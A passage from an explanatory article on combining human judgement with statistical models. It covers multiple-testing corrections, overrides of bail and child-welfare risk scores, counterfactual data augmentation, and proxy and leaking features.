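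The researchers tested this with 48 students and researchers, and excluded three who skipped most of the questions or rushed. The program predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from 824 words and phrases, with only 500 reviews to learn from. Participants used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 words or phrases was relevant. Every slider started at zero for 23 people and at the program's own estimate for the other 22.

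| Answers the program used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| From people who saw no estimates | 1.749 |
| From people who saw estimates, uncorrected | 1.744 |
| From people who saw estimates, corrected | 1.705 |

People's answers improved the model even without the correction, so double counting reduced their benefit but did not eliminate it. The correction improved predictions for all 22 people who saw the estimates and accounts for about 30% of that group's total improvement.

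The correction may also remove too much. Answers from people who saw no estimates had a correlation of 0.33 with those estimates, presumably because both reflected real facts about reviews. Among people who did see the estimates, the correlation after the correction was about zero. Ten of the 22 said they had not paid much attention to the estimates, yet the program corrected their answers too. Their predictions still improved, though by less on average, so some of the benefit may come from something other than undoing double counting.

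Hiding the estimates is a simpler remedy, and here it worked almost as well as showing them uncorrected. But some designs, such as AdaFlock, depend on showing people the training data. With these, a designer can test the resulting features on cases that neither the workers nor the program has seen.

### Useless features that pass a test

Suppose the clinic's doctors suggest 40 tests, all of them useless. The clinic tries each on past patients and keeps any whose results differ between the two diseases at the 5% significance level, so each useless test has a 5% chance of passing. On average, two will pass, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. At $8 a result, using two useless tests on the next 1,000 patients would cost $16,000. The doctors who suggested them could probably explain why they should work, which would make the mistake harder to spot.

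The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of candidates. Each test must then pass at the 0.125% level, and the chance that even one useless test passes is at most 5%. But weak, real features also tend to fail. Suppose one of the 40 tests is positive for 50% of patients with disease B and 35% of those with disease A. With 200 patients, this test has about a 56% chance of passing at the 5% level but only a 13% chance at the stricter level. The scan from the earlier example, positive for 90% and 10%, would pass at either level.

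If the clinic can tolerate an occasional useless test among several good ones, it can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The clinic ranks the candidates from strongest result to weakest. The limit is 0.125% for the first, 0.25% for the second, and so on up to 5% for the last. The clinic finds the lowest-ranked candidate that meets its own limit, then keeps that one and every candidate ranked above it. This limits the expected share of useless tests among those it keeps.

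Another safeguard is to take the two or three tests that passed at the 5% level and try them again on 200 new patients. The chance that at least one useless test passes both rounds is about 10%. The weak but real test passes both about 32% of the time, up from 13% under the Bonferroni correction. The second round needs only about 500 results, compared with 8,000 in the first. It also gives a fairer estimate of how useful the tests are, because the clinic did not choose them for doing well on these new patients.

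Either safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. A correction has to count every candidate anyone tried. If a doctor looked through the results of 30 tests before suggesting one, the clinic would count one candidate instead of 30. New data also stops being an independent test once people react to the results. Daee and colleagues point out that if people can adjust a model after seeing how it does on a validation set, that set is effectively more training data.

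### The broken leg

A person may also know something true about one case that the model cannot include. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians with statistical formulas, imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given night. The formula is usually right, but one day the man breaks his leg. It has no input for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the injury should ignore its prediction.

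People find too many "broken legs", or exceptions to a formula. Suppose a formula with two possible answers is right in 80% of ordinary cases and wrong whenever there is a real exception. A doctor reverses 60 of its predictions, but only ten of the 60 are real exceptions. Reversing those ten corrects ten errors. Of the other 50 predictions, 40 were right and ten were wrong, so reversing them adds a net 30 errors. Overall, the doctor's overrides produce 20 more errors than the formula alone. To break even, at least 37.5% of the overrides would have to be real exceptions.

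Researchers have studied this most closely in bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, distinguishes two kinds of information that a judge has and an algorithm lacks. Some, such as a gang tattoo, helps predict what the defendant will do. The rest, such as a striking manner, is noise that predicts little. The judge sees both at once and isn't told which is which.

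Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on bail cases from New York City. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges might have jailed some of them for good reasons that the records lack, and the program would then underestimate the danger of releasing people with similar records.

One of their solutions relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. The researchers took defendants whom lenient judges had released, and had the program choose the riskiest to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then compare the two sets of decisions using known outcomes. In one of their simulations, the program could either reduce crime (here mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people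 without increasing crime.

To test whether the judges' extra information helped, Kleinberg's team trained a second program to predict the judges' own decisions from the records. This program did better than the judges, just as formulas built from psychologists' judgements did better than the psychologists in the work Dawes described. If the facts that only judges could see had improved their decisions, the program should have done worse without them. The team concluded that whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, was mostly noise.

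That conclusion is about judges on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured individual judges in a large city on the American east coast who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. A judge might override simply to release more people overall, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

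On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often. The difference appeared when Angelova's team repeated the comparison with a formula that predicts the judges' own decisions. The better judges did better than the formula, so their private information seems to have helped. As in New York, the other judges did worse than the formula. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges were more likely to jail other people with low risk scores, although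 this did not reduce misconduct.

In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The link between these answers and performance is only suggestive. Still, a designer who asked all the judges what information the algorithm was missing would mostly hear from people whose overrides do harm. Asking the successful 10% would be better, but identifying them takes many cases and nearly random assignment.

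Other recent findings are more mixed. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined bail hearings for minor offences in Harris County, Texas, and found that small formulas based on court data could capture the judges' decisions in general, which leaves limited room for private information of any kind to affect them. Judges still sometimes treated similar defendants very differently. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Because this estimate is a minimum and concerns the use of known characteristics, it doesn't contradict the 90% figure for overrides.

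Better information could improve predictions about defendants before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six risk tools used at that stage. Given one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who did not, the tools would rank the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that judges often override such tools and that there is little evidence on when this helps.

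### When people catch a real mistake

The best evidence for overrides comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from public records. Some of the program's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so for a time the workers saw scores that were too low or too high.

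De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. The hotline workers evidently recognised many of the dangerous cases that had been scored too low.

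Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, and corrected these noticeably only at the top of the scale. Cases there were flagged, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The hotline workers had a different advantage from the judges in the bail studies, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Besides hearing the call, they could see the correct records that the program had failed to read. The study therefore shows that people can catch a faulty input, but not that their overrides would improve on a correctly calculated score, which most of the judges failed to do. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these workers had learned to make such decisions without the score, and ask whether people who start work after its introduction would catch as many errors.

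College advisers had a different source of information, because they could ask students about their lives. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studies a trial at Georgia State University in which an algorithm flagged students at risk and five specially trained advisers decided how to help. The advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded their interventions from a list of 20, which included recommending career counselling. The researchers adapted the test for experts' extra information described earlier. Five interventions passed at the 5% level, and they estimate that about two thirds of all the advice was plausibly based on facts the algorithm lacked. The advisers' notes mention money problems, personal circumstances and career goals.

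Some of the five passes could be luck. If the team tested all 20 interventions, one would pass by chance on average, or about two if each was tested against both grades and staying enrolled. Luck alone is unlikely to explain all five, but we can't tell from the results which ones are genuine. The researchers also prove that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

The wider trial ran at 11 institutions, and only Georgia State saw significant benefits, including a 7% rise in graduation. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be roughly a 24% chance that at least one of the 11 would show a significant improvement in graduation, so Georgia State's result could be due to chance.

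A broken leg is most useful when the person reports it as a fact and leaves the prediction to the program. For instance, a judge could record that a defendant has just entered drug treatment, and over many cases the program could learn how much that matters. Learning to Ask takes this approach by training its enriched model on people's replies. The approach cannot work for an exception so rare that the data contain no similar case, so a person still has to decide those cases. The institution can at least record the reason for each override and check later whether overrides of that kind were right.

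### Repairs that weaken other features

People can also try to correct a model by editing examples. In counterfactual augmentation, a person changes an example just enough to change its correct label, which is meant to show the model what the label depends on. Workers in *Contradict the Machine* did something similar when they rewrote positive film reviews as negative ones.

Suppose a clinic has 50 patients with disease A, 10 of them with a fever, and 50 with disease B, 40 of them with a fever. Fever is a useful feature, since 80% of patients with a fever have disease B. A doctor makes an edited copy of every record, reversing the scan result and the diagnosis but leaving everything else the same. The copies add 40 patients with a fever and disease A, and 10 with a fever and disease B. Fever is then equally common in both diseases in the combined data, so the model learns to use the scan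 and ignore fever, even though every edit was correct.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove for a simple linear model that such partial editing can be worse than no editing if the edited features carry too little of the useful information. They then test this on a language task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, a person can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three".

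The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on sets of 1,400 examples. In each edited set, half the examples were originals and half were copies with one kind of edit. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent on test examples that people had created with different kinds of edit.

| Training examples | Words inserted | Words replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
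| No edits | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Words inserted | 79.3 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Words replaced | 68.6 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 66.0 |

Each kind of edit helped with test examples of the same kind and hurt with the other kinds shown here. The largest drop in accuracy was 14 points, on changes of negation. Replacing whole phrases, a broader kind of edit, did less damage but still lowered accuracy on numbers and negation by about three points.

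The model also learned a new shortcut from the edits. People often create a contradiction by adding "not", so negation became an even stronger sign of contradiction in the edited data than in the original. On a test where sentences contained a negation but did not contradict each other, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

The obvious remedy is to collect more varied edits. When Joshi and He used more kinds of edit but kept the number of examples at 1,400, accuracy on a different dataset rose. A designer could therefore ask each worker for a different kind of change. The adaptive comparisons of Zou and colleagues similarly stop workers from repeating the obvious feature.

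Even so, editing examples may not be the best use of people's time. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that edited examples improved a model no more than the same number of ordinary ones, and could make it less reliable on difficult cases. They still see value in using expert edits to test a model. Current models are far stronger than the ones in these experiments, and may already have learned many of the features that small sets of edits leave out.

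### Features that stand in for something else

A feature can pass every statistical test and still be one the model should not use, because it is a proxy for a protected trait such as race. Suppose a town has 500 people from each of two ethnic groups, and 450 of the first group but 50 of the second live in the north. A model without a column for ethnicity could still flag everyone in the north as high risk, which would include 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

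Asking people for features may bring in more of these proxies, since neighbourhood is an easy suggestion to make, and a search for useful features may then favour them. If police patrol the north more heavily, people there will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and an address will predict arrests better than it predicts crime. Collecting more arrest data in the same way will only reproduce the pattern.

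Past contact with public services can be a proxy for poverty, because a family that asks the government for help leaves more records than one that pays for help privately. The Allegheny score relies partly on such contact. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the highest scores more often in poorer neighbourhoods, and introducing the score did not significantly change racial differences in who was investigated. But these findings are about how workers used the score, and don't establish that the score itself treats rich and poor families alike.

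If an expert objects to a feature, a designer can respond in several ways, according to Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*. One is to delete the feature. Another is to add data in which it no longer predicts the outcome. The designer can also change the training goal:

new loss = original loss + λ × penalty

The penalty might grow with the difference between the rates at which two groups are flagged, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to reduce that difference.

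Deleting a protected trait from the data is the simplest option but often the weakest, because other columns may carry the same information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that American risk tools leave out race but usually include age, and that Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. Deleting a trait can also hurt the people it describes. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that leaves out gender can overestimate women's risk. To detect either problem, someone has to record the trait for at least a sample of people, even if the model never uses it.

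Other features leak the answer. Suppose a nurse suggests recording whether a patient has a referral to a specialist ward. In the clinic's past records, 78 of the 80 patients with disease B have one, and none of the 120 with disease A do. A model using this feature is right for 198 of the 200 patients, or 99%. But doctors write the referral only after they diagnose disease B, so no new patient has one when the model makes its prediction. The model therefore predicts disease A for every new patient and is right 60% of the time.

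Neither safeguard against chance would catch this, because the relationship is real and appears in any fresh sample of old records. The clinic has to find out when each value becomes available and train the model only on what staff knew at the time of the prediction. That can be difficult when a database keeps only the latest version of a record. In Allegheny County, the person listed as the suspected abuser sometimes changed as a case developed, so a record retrieved later could differ from what the hotline worker had seen. A safer test is to run the model on new patients for a few months without showing anyone its predictions, save each prediction with that day's version of the record, and compare the predictions with the eventual diagnoses.
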